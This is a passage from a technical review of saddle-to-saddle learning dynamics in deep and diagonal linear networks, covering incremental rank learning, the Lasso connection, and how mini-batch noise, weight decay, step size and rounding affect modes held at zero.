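They compared this algorithm with ordinary training on a matrix-completion task, using a four-layer network of width 100 and a 10 by 10 target of rank 3. The loss plateaued three times, and the path of the weights, projected onto a plane, stayed close to the algorithm's three successive paths.

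Li and colleagues ran a more quantitative test with a 20 by 20 target matrix of rank 3 and 30% of its entries known. For each of several starting sizes, they trained two-layer networks from 20 random starts and measured the distance from gradient descent to the greedy path. The distance shrank towards zero as the starting size did. Gradient descent came much closer to the saddles in networks with three or more layers than with two layers, as the aligned solution predicts.

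The clause about local minima holds only under some restriction on the data. In the earlier example, where the input strength is 9 for the $s = 3$ mode and 1 for the $s = 2$ mode, the network first approaches the saddle containing only the $s = 3$ mode. A network with one hidden unit could lower the loss further by turning towards the other mode, so this saddle isn't a local minimum even at width 1. The path stops there because the input directions line up exactly with the modes.

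### Arriving from a bad direction

At the origin, a Gaussian initialisation almost certainly has some component along the fastest escape direction. Training adds no new randomness at later saddles. The network reaches each one with a small deviation left over from the previous saddle, which the loss has stretched and rotated along the way. If too little of that deviation lies along the fastest escape direction, a slower direction could become large first and lead the network to a different saddle.

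For two layers, Li and colleagues assume that at some moment the path is close to the saddle and at least a fixed fraction of its displacement points along the fastest escape direction, however small the initialisation. Under this assumption, they prove that the next phase follows the greedy algorithm. If $U$ starts out invertible, it stays invertible, so the component along the escape direction can't be exactly zero, but it could still become negligible relative to the rest of the displacement as the initialisation shrinks.

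The running example satisfies the assumption. After the closest approach to the rank-1 saddle, the mode of strength 2 makes up most of the displacement, and the weakest mode contributes far less. No one has shown that the assumption holds for a general loss. Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle. If its path converges, it must therefore leave the rank-1 saddle eventually, but their result doesn't determine when or in which direction.

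The remainder also depends on earlier rounds. In the timetable above, the weights for strengths 2 and 1 start at the same size but have sizes $\alpha^{1/3}$ and $\alpha^{2/3}$ respectively when the strongest mode becomes visible. This difference favours the strength-2 mode, which would have come next anyway. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the next saddle always depends only on the current one, and point out that in some other dynamical systems it also depends on the route taken to get there. They also leave open how close the weights must be to an invariant set to reach the neighbourhood of its fixed point before drifting away.

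Jacot and colleagues suggest adding a little Gaussian noise near each saddle, which would put the weights in a generic position again. The noise changes the training algorithm, so this approach wouldn't prove the conjecture for gradient flow.

Martin and colleagues use an exact solution to follow all the modes at once from their special two-layer start, so they don't need to analyse each saddle separately. No such solution is available for general losses or for deeper networks with Gaussian weights.

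### Why later saddles are harder to analyse in deep networks

With three or more layers, the loss also has a different shape around the later saddles than around the origin. Near the origin, the leading term of the loss has the same degree $L$ in every direction. Halving the starting weights therefore produces the same path at half the size, and training takes $2^{L-2}$ times as long to follow it. Jacot and colleagues use this scaling to study ever smaller starting weights by following a single start for longer.

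The scaling fails at the rank-1 saddle. The loss curves upwards in the directions that change the learned mode, so displacements there shrink exponentially. The curvature is zero in the directions that add a new mode, and the loss changes only at order $L$. In the three-layer running example, the error in the strongest amplitude shrinks at a rate of about 13, while the factors of the next mode grow at a relative rate of only 0.06 when they have reached 0.03. Halving the displacement halves this growth rate but leaves the decay rate unchanged, so no single rescaling of time works for both.

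Jacot and colleagues note that, along the flat directions at a later saddle, the loss looks much as it does near the origin. A proof would have to show that the curved directions don't upset this similarity during the long time training spends near the saddle. For networks of four or more layers, it would presumably also have to rule out getting stuck again at each saddle.

Recent work has extended the first step more than the later ones. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) follows a broader class of networks after they leave the origin, using a proof inspired by Li and colleagues'. It describes the full sequence as a conjecture outside a few special models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the full course of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Rawal and DeWeese's 2026 theorem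 ends with the first escape. None of these results covers the passage from the rank-1 saddle to the rank-2 saddle in a deep linear network with Gaussian starting weights.

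## For which models has the whole sequence been proved?

Researchers have proved the whole sequence for two simpler kinds of model. The first is the diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own chain of weights. The proofs cover correlated inputs, where learning one input can change what the network does with the others. The second is matrix factorisation with a known symmetric target, where the equations have exact or nearly exact solutions. For deep linear networks in general, the path beyond the rank-1 saddle is still a conjecture.

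### One chain of weights per input

A diagonal linear network has a single output and no connections between its inputs. With two layers, input $i$ is multiplied by two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the output is $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ with $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. This is ordinary linear regression, except that each coefficient $\beta_i$ is a product of trained weights.

Let $r_i$ be the correlation between input $i$ and the desired output, and let $\Sigma$ again be the input covariance. The vector $g = r - \Sigma\beta$ then holds each input's correlation with the remaining error, and gradient flow is

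$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = g_i\, v_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i\, u_i .$$

If $u_i$ and $v_i$ both start at zero, neither changes, and the network never uses input $i$. Unlike the zero modes of a full matrix network, a zero chain stays at zero even when the inputs are correlated, because the architecture connects each chain to a single input. In a deeper diagonal network, the two-zero rule applies to each chain separately.

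On whitened inputs, $g_i = r_i - \beta_i$, so each chain is a two-factor system of strength $r_i$. With $r = (3, 2, 1)$, the three coefficients behave exactly like the three amplitudes of the running example. When the inputs are correlated, $g_i$ also depends on the other coefficients, which links the chains.

### How the network chooses the next input

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start every chain at $u_i = \sqrt2\,\alpha$ and $v_i = 0$. The sum $u_i + v_i$ grows at the relative rate $g_i$ and the difference $u_i - v_i$ shrinks at the same rate, so

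$$\beta_i(t) = \alpha^2 \sinh\!\left(2\int_0^t g_i\, dt'\right).$$

The coefficient stays negligible until the accumulated correlation in this integral reaches about $\pm\ln(1/\alpha)$. Dividing the integral by $\ln(1/\alpha)$ gives a score $z_i$, which changes at the rate $g_i$ in rescaled time $\tau = t/\ln(1/\alpha)$. In the limit of small $\alpha$, the coefficient can be positive only if the score is exactly 1 and negative only if it is exactly $-1$. At any score in between, the coefficient is zero.

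Pesme and Flammarion show that these conditions determine the whole path. The network and all the scores start at zero, and then three steps repeat.

1. While the network waits at a saddle, $g$ is constant, so every score moves at a constant speed. For inputs with non-zero coefficients, $g_i = 0$ and the score stays at 1 or $-1$.
2. The wait ends when another score reaches a threshold. For an input with score $z_i$, this takes a time of $(1 - z_i)/g_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $(1 + z_i)/|g_i|$ if it is negative. The input with the shortest time comes next.
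3. The network jumps to the coefficients that minimise the loss under a sign constraint. Inputs with a score of 1 may not have negative coefficients, inputs with a score of $-1$ may not have positive ones, and all other coefficients must be zero.

The loss falls at every jump, and the process stops at a global minimum. If there are several, it stops at the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

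Pesme and Flammarion prove that gradient flow converges to this sequence as $\alpha$ shrinks, uniformly over any closed interval of rescaled time that contains no jump. The theorem covers any number of inputs and examples, and its only assumption about the data is that the inputs are in "general position". This means that if each input's values across the examples are treated as a point, whose sign may be reversed, no such point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others. Data from a continuous probability distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1, and the condition ensures that step 3 has a unique answer. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the match deteriorated quickly after each saddle.

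Which input the network learns next depends on the whole history of training, because the scores carry over from one saddle to the next. Take three inputs of unit strength with $r = (1, 0.9, 0.1)$, where input 1 has a correlation of 0.4 with input 2 and $-0.9$ with input 3. The network learns input 1 at $\tau = 1$. The remaining error then has a correlation of 0.5 with input 2 and 1 with input 3, so chain 3 grows twice as fast as chain 2. The network still learns input 2 next, because input 2 already has a score of 0.9 and needs only another 0.2 units of time, while input 3 needs 0.9.

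The greedy rule that Li and colleagues describe for matrix factorisation would pick input 3, the fastest escape direction. Pesme and Flammarion note that, for diagonal networks, such a rule amounts to orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that doesn't always reach the solution with the smallest absolute coefficients. So at least in this model, the current saddle alone doesn't determine the next one.

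### Two correlated inputs

A two-input example from Pesme and Flammarion's paper shows what correlation can do. Let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best coefficients are $(-0.2, 2)$. The three steps give the following path.

| Rescaled time $\tau$ | Coefficients | Correlations with the error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
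| 0 to 5 | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.2, 0.16)$ | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | $(0.2, 0)$ | $(0, 0.12)$ | 0.12 |
| 6.67 to 23.33 | $(0, 1.6)$ | $(-0.12, 0)$ | 0.012 |
| After 23.33 | $(-0.2, 2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |

The first coefficient rises to 0.2, returns to zero and then becomes negative. Input 1 correlates positively with the desired output only because it correlates with input 2, so the network at first uses it as a substitute for input 2. Once the network learns to use input 2 itself, a positive coefficient on input 1 increases the error.

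The network can't go straight from $(0.2, 0)$ to the best coefficients. At the second jump both scores are 1, and the first has to fall to $-1$ before its coefficient can become negative. At a rate of 0.12, this takes 16.67 units of rescaled time, more than twice as long as everything before it. During this wait the first coefficient's factors are tiny but not zero, so the chain can still grow even though the coefficient looks inactive.

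Independent modes can't do this. On whitened inputs, each coefficient moves steadily towards $r_i$, whatever the others do.

### When do learned inputs stay learned?

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved the full path a year earlier for data on which no coefficient ever returns to zero. In this version each coefficient is the square of a single weight, divided by four, so it can't be negative. It obeys

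$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = \beta_i\, g_i ,$$

which again leaves a coefficient at zero if it starts there. The theorem requires every input to have a positive correlation with the desired output, and no two inputs to have a positive correlation with each other. These conditions also rule out having more inputs than examples. The starting coefficients must all be positive, but they may shrink as different powers of a common small number.

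Under these conditions, learning one input can only raise the other inputs' correlations with the error. Suppose two inputs of unit strength have a correlation of $-0.5$, and $r = (3, 2)$. The network learns input 1 at $\tau = 1/3$ with a coefficient of 3, which raises input 2's correlation with the error from 2 to 3.5. The network therefore learns input 2 at $\tau \approx 0.43$ instead of 0.5. Berthier shows that if the coefficients start small enough, they all increase throughout training, so the set of inputs in use only grows.

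Pesme and Flammarion found a milder condition that also prevents returns. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the target's non-zero coefficients are few and differ enough in size, the network learns one input per jump, starting with the largest coefficient. It learns a coefficient of size $|\beta_i|$ at about $\tau = 1/|\beta_i|$.

A coefficient can return to zero during training even when the data aren't specially designed. In one experiment, Pesme and Flammarion drew seven inputs independently but used only five examples, and the target depended on two of the inputs. A coefficient still returned to zero, because small samples contain accidental correlations.

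The paper also gives a three-input example in which the coefficients go from $(3, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 10, 0)$ and then to $(1, 9, 10)$. At the middle saddle, the error is exactly uncorrelated with input 1, so input 1's score stays at 1. When input 3 becomes available, input 1 returns in the same jump, with its original sign and no separate waiting period.

### The connection with the Lasso

The Lasso is a regression method that minimises the loss plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$. Larger values of $\lambda$ give solutions with fewer non-zero coefficients. At a solution, $g_i = \lambda$ for positive coefficients, $g_i = -\lambda$ for negative ones, and $|g_i| \le \lambda$ for those at zero.

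With $\lambda = 1/\tau$, the Lasso conditions match the network's except that they use $\tau g_i$, computed from the current coefficients, in place of the accumulated correlation. Because $g$ is an affine function of the coefficients, the accumulated correlation equals $\tau$ times the correlation at the time-averaged coefficients. The time average therefore satisfies the Lasso conditions as long as each coefficient keeps its sign once it leaves zero. If a coefficient returns to zero, the conditions can fail because its average is still non-zero while its score has moved away from the threshold.

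Berthier proved that, under the conditions of the 2022 theorem, the averaged path converges to the Lasso path, and the inputs in use at time $\tau$ are those with non-zero Lasso coefficients at $\lambda = 1/\tau$. The network's path before averaging has jumps, whereas the Lasso path is continuous.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) extends the result on averages to general data. The result is exact if each Lasso coefficient, divided by $\lambda$, only rises or only falls as $\lambda$ shrinks. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four inputs and three examples. When it fails, the paper bounds how far the average's Lasso objective exceeds the minimum, and the bound grows with the size of the violation.

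The two-input example violates the condition only mildly. At $\tau = 10$, the averaged coefficients are about $(0.033, 0.533)$, while the Lasso solution at $\lambda = 0.1$ is $(0, 0.6)$. Their Lasso objectives are 0.123 and 0.122.

Least angle regression (LARS), a standard algorithm for tracing the Lasso path, also adds and removes inputs step by step. Pesme and Flammarion point out that LARS can start from any point on the path, whereas the network's rule needs the accumulated scores. After submitting their paper, they learned that researchers in compressed sensing had already published the same rule under the name "adaptive inverse scale space method".

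### Deeper diagonal networks

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) extended the path rule to chains of three or more weights. Earlier work on deep chains required the starting weights to be in special proportions. The new result allows almost any proportions, and the path depends on them.

Suppose a chain's factors start at $\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_L$, with $a_L$ the smallest in size and the product of the others positive. The conserved differences tie all the factors to the smallest one, so a single integral measures how far the chain has to travel before its coefficient becomes visible:

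$$D^+ = \int_{a_L}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{\prod_{j<L}\sqrt{x^2 + a_j^2 - a_L^2}} .$$

The distance $D^-$ to a visible negative coefficient is the same integral, taken from $-\infty$ to $a_L$. Zhao and colleagues describe the next input as being chosen by distance divided by speed, where the speed is $|g_i|$. The actual waiting time also contains a factor of $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$, as in other deep linear networks. In the path rule, the thresholds $1$ and $-1$ become $D^+$ and $-D^-$.

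The theorem requires each chain to have a unique smallest factor. If the two smallest factors tie at a non-zero size, the distance to one sign is infinite, so the coefficient can never reach it. The same tie traps a mode whose amplitude starts with the wrong sign.

For a three-layer chain that starts at $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha/2)$, the distance is about 1.21 for a positive coefficient and 2.42 for a negative one, so a negative coefficient takes twice as long to appear. A chain that starts at $(\alpha, \alpha, 0)$ has a distance of $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ in both directions. Suppose input 1 in the two-input example has this second chain and input 2 has the first. In units of $1/\alpha$, input 1 would take $1.57/0.2 \approx 7.9$ and input 2 takes $1.21/0.16 \approx 7.6$. The network now learns input 2 first and goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1.6)$ to $(-0.2, 2)$, so the first coefficient never becomes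 positive.

When many solutions fit the data, the starting proportions can change which one the network reaches. The network minimises a weighted sum of absolute coefficients, where $D^+$ weights the positive coefficients and $D^-$ the negative ones. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two examples of four inputs. With equal weights, the network reaches a solution that uses inputs 3 and 4, while halving the weight on input 1 leads to one that uses inputs 1 and 4. In an ordinary two-layer diagonal network, starting every weight in proportion to $\alpha$ makes all the distances equal in the limit, so the starting proportions no longer affect the solution.

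The result for deeper networks is weaker in some respects. It shows that the path passes arbitrarily close to each saddle on the list as $\alpha$ shrinks, and that training ends at the last point. It doesn't prove convergence at each rescaled time. It also requires data that the network can fit exactly and a unique next input at every step. A further condition excludes cases like the three-input example, where an input is at zero while its score is still on the threshold.

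### When a matrix product is close to each best low-rank fit

The remaining theorems return to matrices and give explicit time windows for each rank. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, study a two-layer model whose layers share their weights, so $W = UU^T$. The target $M$ must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and its non-zero singular values must be distinct. With a loss scaled to match the balanced two-layer equation, gradient flow gives

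$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WM + MW - 2W^2 .$$

This equation is nonlinear, but if $W$ is invertible, its inverse obeys a linear one. When $M$ is invertible too, the solution is

$$W(t) = \left[M^{-1} + e^{-Mt}\left(W(0)^{-1} - M^{-1}\right)e^{-Mt}\right]^{-1} .$$

Min and Vidal's version also covers targets with missing modes. The formula doesn't require an aligned start, so it applies even when the modes interfere with one another. A small start makes $W(0)^{-1}$ huge, but the exponentials shrink its entries for strong modes first. Once those entries are negligible, the network has learned the strong modes, while the entries for weak modes are still large and keep those modes near zero.

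Let the start be $w_0$ times a fixed invertible matrix, which requires $U$ to have at least as many columns as rows. Min and Vidal prove that $W$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best rank-$k$ approximation to $M$ throughout the interval

$$\frac{\ln(C/w_0)}{2s_k} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{\ln(c/w_0)}{2s_{k+1}} ,$$

provided that $w_0$ is small enough for all the intervals to exist. They measure the distance by the largest singular value of the difference. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on $\epsilon$, the target and the shape of the start, but not on $w_0$. For an aligned start with $W(0) = w_0 I$, they are $c = \epsilon$ and $C = s_1^2/\epsilon$. In the running example with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $w_0 = 10^{-12}$, the intervals are:

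| Rank | Strengths learned | Guaranteed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.36 to 6.33 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 8.03 to 12.66 |
| 3 | 3, 2 and 1 | From 16.07 |

The theorem guarantees a rank-1 interval only if $w_0$ is below about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. In the aligned case, this is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the logistic solution gives a true limit of about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. For other starts, the theorem requires a smaller $w_0$ if the starting matrix or its inverse is large. Min and Vidal note that bounding the sizes of these matrices would extend the result to random starts with high probability. They leave narrower factors and asymmetric targets to future work, although the exact solution of Martin and colleagues covers general targets from a special start.

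Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, cover networks with two or more layers, each with its own weights. They assume a symmetric target and start every layer at $\alpha I$, which is aligned with any such target. Their intervals concern the effective rank, the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest. In the running example, the effective rank is 1 after the first mode, 1.67 after the second and 2 at the end.

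An experiment tested the prediction on a 200 by 200 target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and all others zero, using a two-layer network with $\alpha = 0.01$. The initialisation was a multiple of the identity, which has equal singular values, so the effective rank started at 200. It fell to a plateau at 1, then rose to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6. It stayed within 0.1 of these values during the predicted intervals.

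A matching effective rank is weaker evidence than a small distance between matrices, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. The predicted intervals in this experiment required the strongest eigenvalue to have reached only one seventeenth of its final size, so the effective rank can be close to 1 while the loss has barely fallen.

The interval theorems of Chou and colleagues assume that the target has no negative eigenvalues. From identical layers, gradient descent learns only the positive eigenvalues, because the negative ones act like balanced modes that start with the wrong sign. Starting one layer slightly smaller than the rest removes this balance, and Chou and colleagues prove that gradient descent then recovers the whole target if its steps are small enough.

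Both matrix results use a loss that compares every entry of $W$ with a known target, so they don't cover matrix completion.

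## Do noise, step size and weight decay free a mode or hold it at zero?

The results so far mostly assume gradient flow on the whole dataset. In practice, people train on mini-batches with finite steps, often with weight decay and optimisers such as Adam or Muon. None of these can change a hidden unit whose weights are all exactly zero, but some can move a mode away from zero if other units can represent it. Noise and weight decay can also push a mode to zero when gradient flow would have learned it.

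### Mini-batches and zero hidden units

A zero hidden unit has a zero gradient on any data, and therefore on every mini-batch. Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove this in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) for every batch size, every learning rate and every activation function that is zero at zero.

Independent noise added to the weights, by contrast, doesn't vanish when the weights are zero. If it moves both factors of an inactive mode to a millionth, the mode can grow like any other mode that starts that small.

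### How mini-batches move a zero mode

A zero mode is easier to move away from zero than a zero unit, because the inputs in a batch are never exactly whitened. We can see this with just the two strongest modes of the running example and outputs that are exactly $y = Mx$. One hidden unit is halfway through learning the mode of strength 3, with both factors equal to $\sqrt{1.5}$, and the other unit is zero. The inputs are uncorrelated in the full dataset, but in a batch of 100 examples they typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative.

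With a correlation of 0.1, one step at a learning rate of 0.01 gives the active unit an incoming weight of 0.0018 from input 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.0024 to output 2. The amplitude of mode 2 rises from zero to 0.0000045. A correlation of $-0.1$ makes both weights negative and leaves their product the same, so these pushes don't cancel over many batches. On average, they raise the amplitude at the rate

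$$\frac{\eta}{b}\, s_2\, w_1 (s_1 - w_1),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ the batch size.

As shown earlier, an intruding mode can take over a unit only if it is stronger than the mode the unit has already learned.

Suppose an aligned two-layer network has learned the modes of strength 3 and 1, and its third unit is zero. Full-batch training never leaves this state, and the loss stays at 2. With mini-batches, the network replaces the mode of strength 1 with the mode of strength 2, and the loss falls to about 0.5. It can't fall further because the third unit is still zero. Mini-batch noise can therefore change which modes the network learns, but it can't increase their number beyond the number of independent units.

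### Does noise change the order of learning?

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models mini-batch training as gradient flow plus a continuous random walk. For an aligned, balanced mode, the variance of the noise per unit of time is

$$D = \frac{\eta}{b}\, L^2 \left[\,2(s - w)^2 + \sigma^2\,\right] w^{\,4 - 4/L},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any random errors in the training outputs, known as label noise.

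Without label noise, $\sqrt D$ is exactly $\sqrt{2\eta/b}$ times the gradient-flow speed $L w^{2-2/L}(s-w)$. The noise is therefore small while the mode is near zero, largest while the mode grows, and zero once the network has learned it. It peaks at $w = s/2$ with two layers and at $w = 3s/5$ with four. The paper concludes that the noise contains information about which mode is about to be learned, but that modes are still learned in order of strength.

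The model also includes an average drift caused by the noise. This drift should be zero at $w = 0$, because if the only mode in a network has zero weights, every batch gradient is zero and there is no noise. The paper's formula for two layers isn't zero there, so it would free the mode. Without label noise, deriving the drift from the two factors gives $2(\eta/b)\,w(s-w)^2$, which is zero at $w = 0$.

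The experiments dropped the assumptions of alignment and balance. They used 12 by 12 weight matrices with small Gaussian starting weights, a target with strengths 1, 0.7 and 0.4, a learning rate of 0.005 and one example per batch. The network learned the modes in order, and the noise in each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode, as predicted. The peak noise was proportional to the learning rate and to $1/b$. Most cross-talk terms stayed small, but a few rose while the network was learning a mode. The layers became more balanced relative to the size of their weights, mainly because the weights grew.

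The model was much less accurate about timing. In one comparison, actual mini-batch training took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took 30. The equation for a single mode doesn't explain this gap. For two layers, it predicts that noise multiplies a mode's early growth rate by $1 - \eta s/b$, a slowdown of only 0.5% for the strongest mode here.

### When noise pulls a mode to zero

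Noise that multiplies a weight can make it shrink in a typical run even when its average across runs grows. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The weight therefore shrinks towards zero in a typical run, while a few runs with unusually many 1.5s keep the average growing.

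Under Ziyin's general condition for finite steps, weights collapse when the average logarithm of the multiplier is negative. Noisy training can therefore converge to a saddle that full-batch gradient descent would leave.

Chen and colleagues work out the threshold for aligned, balanced modes in a two-layer network. In their model, the gradient noise has an amplitude $\zeta$ that doesn't depend on the mode. While a mode is small, its typical amplitude changes like

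$$e^{(2s - \eta\zeta^2)\,t},$$

so modes weaker than $\eta\zeta^2/2$ collapse. If $\eta\zeta^2 = 3$ in the running example, the threshold is 1.5 and the network loses only the weakest mode.

The collapse is reversible because the weights never quite reach zero. If we lower the learning rate tenfold, the threshold drops to 0.15 and the weakest mode can grow again. But after a time of 20 at the higher learning rate, its typical amplitude has shrunk by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. At the lower rate, it takes a time of about 12 to regain its initial size. Chen and colleagues use this delay to explain why a long period at a large learning rate affects what a network learns after the rate drops.

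This seems to conflict with the finding that noise leaves the order of learning intact, mainly because the two results involve different amounts and kinds of noise. Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ acts like the noise in the collapse model and gives a threshold of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2b)$. With the settings above and the label-noise variance of 0.1 that the paper also tested, the threshold is 0.00025, far below the weakest mode's strength of 0.4. Without label noise, the noise from a mode's own error shrinks with $s$, so it doesn't make weak modes especially likely to collapse. It would make a mode collapse only if $\eta s$ exceeded $b$.

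### Weight decay with two layers

Weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate proportional to its size. Let $\lambda$ now stand for its strength, so that it adds $\tfrac12\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The factors of an aligned two-layer mode then obey

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab) - \lambda a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab) - \lambda b .$$

Two zero factors still stay at zero. For balanced factors, the product rule gives

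$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - \lambda - w).$$

This is the earlier logistic equation with $s - \lambda$ in place of $s$. A mode stronger than $\lambda$ ends at $s - \lambda$, and a weaker mode decays to zero. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the running example ends with amplitudes 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

Weight decay also slows the learning of the surviving modes, especially the weak ones. For modes that start at an amplitude of $10^{-6}$, a decay of 0.5 raises the half-learning time from 2.5 to 2.9 for the strongest mode and from 6.9 to 13.1 for the weakest. Decay lowers the final amplitude, so the half-learning times with decay are the times to reach half of that lower value.

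Unequal factors don't prevent this. Gradient flow alone preserves the difference $a^2 - b^2$, and a nonzero difference keeps the mode away from the origin, but weight decay shrinks that difference like $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

A one-layer network has no such threshold. Its amplitude ends at $s/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller than $s$ but never zero.

### Weight decay with three layers

With three layers, a balanced mode with factors $a$ obeys

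$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left[\,a(s - a^3) - \lambda\,\right].$$

Near $a = 0$ the bracket is close to $-\lambda$, so any sufficiently small initial $a$ shrinks to zero, no matter how strong the mode is. The learning term is proportional to $a^2$ and the decay term to $a$, so the decay term is larger when $a$ is small enough.

A mode can rest at a non-zero size only if $a(s - a^3) = \lambda$ has a solution. The left side is largest at $a^3 = s/4$, so a stable, learned state exists only if

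$$\lambda < \frac{3s}{4}\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The learned state has a lower penalised loss than zero only when $\lambda$ is below $(s/2)^{4/3}$. Between these two limits, the network can stay in the learned state even though zero has a lower penalised loss.

| Strength | Two layers: learned state exists below | Three layers: learned state exists below | Three layers: learned state beats zero below |
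|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Even when a learned state exists, a mode reaches it only if it starts large enough. In a three-layer network with weak decay, the mode's factors must start above about $\lambda/s$. With $\lambda = 0.015$ and factors starting at 0.01, modes of strength 3 and 2 grow, but a mode of strength 1 decays to zero. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, all three modes decay to zero once the starting weights are small enough. The staircase limit in networks with three or more layers therefore requires $\lambda$ to shrink along with the starting weights.

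In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) study networks with a single output, where the strength $s$ is the length of the input-output correlation vector. With one hidden layer and equal decay in both layers, they prove that zero is the global minimum exactly when $s \le \lambda$. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum. For two hidden layers of one unit each, whitened inputs and no noise in the hidden units, their condition for a non-zero solution reduces to the three-layer formula above.

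They also point out that standard initialisations can start a deep network inside the region that leads to zero if the target is weak. Starting one layer at zero and the others at the identity avoids this problem when the decay is mild. For example, with $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalised loss starting from factors $(1, 1, 0)$ soon falls below its value at the origin. Gradient flow never raises this loss, so the mode can't end at zero.

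### One-way drops in rank

Noise and weight decay together can make a deep network lose modes it has already learned. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies this in matrix completion with three or more layers. Weight decay creates several local minima with different ranks, and some have a higher rank than the known entries require.

For each rank $r$, they define a region of nearly balanced weights that contains all the minima of rank $r$ or less and none of higher rank. They prove that, for small enough weight decay and learning rates, a network trained on randomly drawn entries eventually enters this region and never leaves it, because weight decay shrinks small singular values faster than any entry can make them grow. Independent Gaussian noise, by contrast, could always move the network back to a higher rank.

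The proof that training enters the region relies on a very unlikely event, in which every entry drawn during $T$ steps comes from the same $r$ columns. The other columns then get no gradient from the data, so weight decay shrinks them. In a 2 by 2 problem with $r = 1$, this event has probability at least $(1/2)^T$, where $T$ is of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this lower bound is about $2^{-50}$, or $10^{-15}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in $T$.

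Drops can happen much sooner than this bound suggests. With those settings, a three-layer network dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot also started new runs from this one at different times, with low noise and weak decay. Only the runs that started after the drop recovered the missing entry. On a harder version of the task, all five networks with four layers dropped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three layers did. The experiments are small, and Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the waiting time can be "absurdly large".

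The theorem guarantees a drop to any rank of at least 1, even a rank too low to fit the data. The paper therefore recommends training long enough to remove the excess rank, but not much longer.

### Finite steps

A zero gradient gives a zero step at any learning rate, so larger steps can't free an inactive mode. But they can put an active mode exactly at zero, which gradient flow can't do in finite time. In the two-factor system, one step multiplies $a + b$ by $1 + \eta(s - ab)$ and $a - b$ by $1 - \eta(s - ab)$. If $(a, b) = (1, -1)$, $s = 3$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the sum is zero and the second multiplier is $1 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0$, so the mode lands on $(0, 0)$ in one step and stays there. This requires the weights and step size to match exactly, so it almost never happens from a random start.

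Multiplying these two factors together shows how finite steps affect balance:

$$a^2 - b^2 \;\to\; (a^2 - b^2)\left[\,1 - \eta^2 (s - ab)^2\,\right].$$

With ordinary step sizes, the imbalance shrinks slightly at each step until the network has learned the mode, and then stops changing.

### Rounding error

Rounding is unlikely to disturb weights that are individually zero, but many zero modes are combinations of non-zero weights that cancel. This happens when the target's singular directions aren't the coordinate axes. In standard double precision, the cancellation leaves errors of about $10^{-16}$. A two-layer network with enough independent hidden units can amplify factors of that size enough to half learn the modes of strength 3, 2 and 1 at times of roughly 12, 19 and 37. With three layers and all three factors at $10^{-16}$, the wait is of order $10^{16}$, so the mode is effectively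 stuck.

Low precision can also hold an active mode in place. In a three-layer mode of strength 1, with factors of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step should increase a factor by one part in 10,000. Sixteen-bit half precision can't represent so small a relative change, so the computer rounds the result back to the old value and the mode never grows. In a two-layer mode with the same values, each factor would grow by 1% per step, which half precision can represent.

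### Steps too large to settle

At the balanced minimum, the loss curves most sharply along the direction that changes the strongest mode. The curvature for a mode of strength $s$ is $L s^{2-2/L}$, and gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the strongest mode's curvature. For three layers, this limit is about 0.154 if the strongest mode has strength 3, 0.265 if it has strength 2, and 0.667 if it has strength 1.

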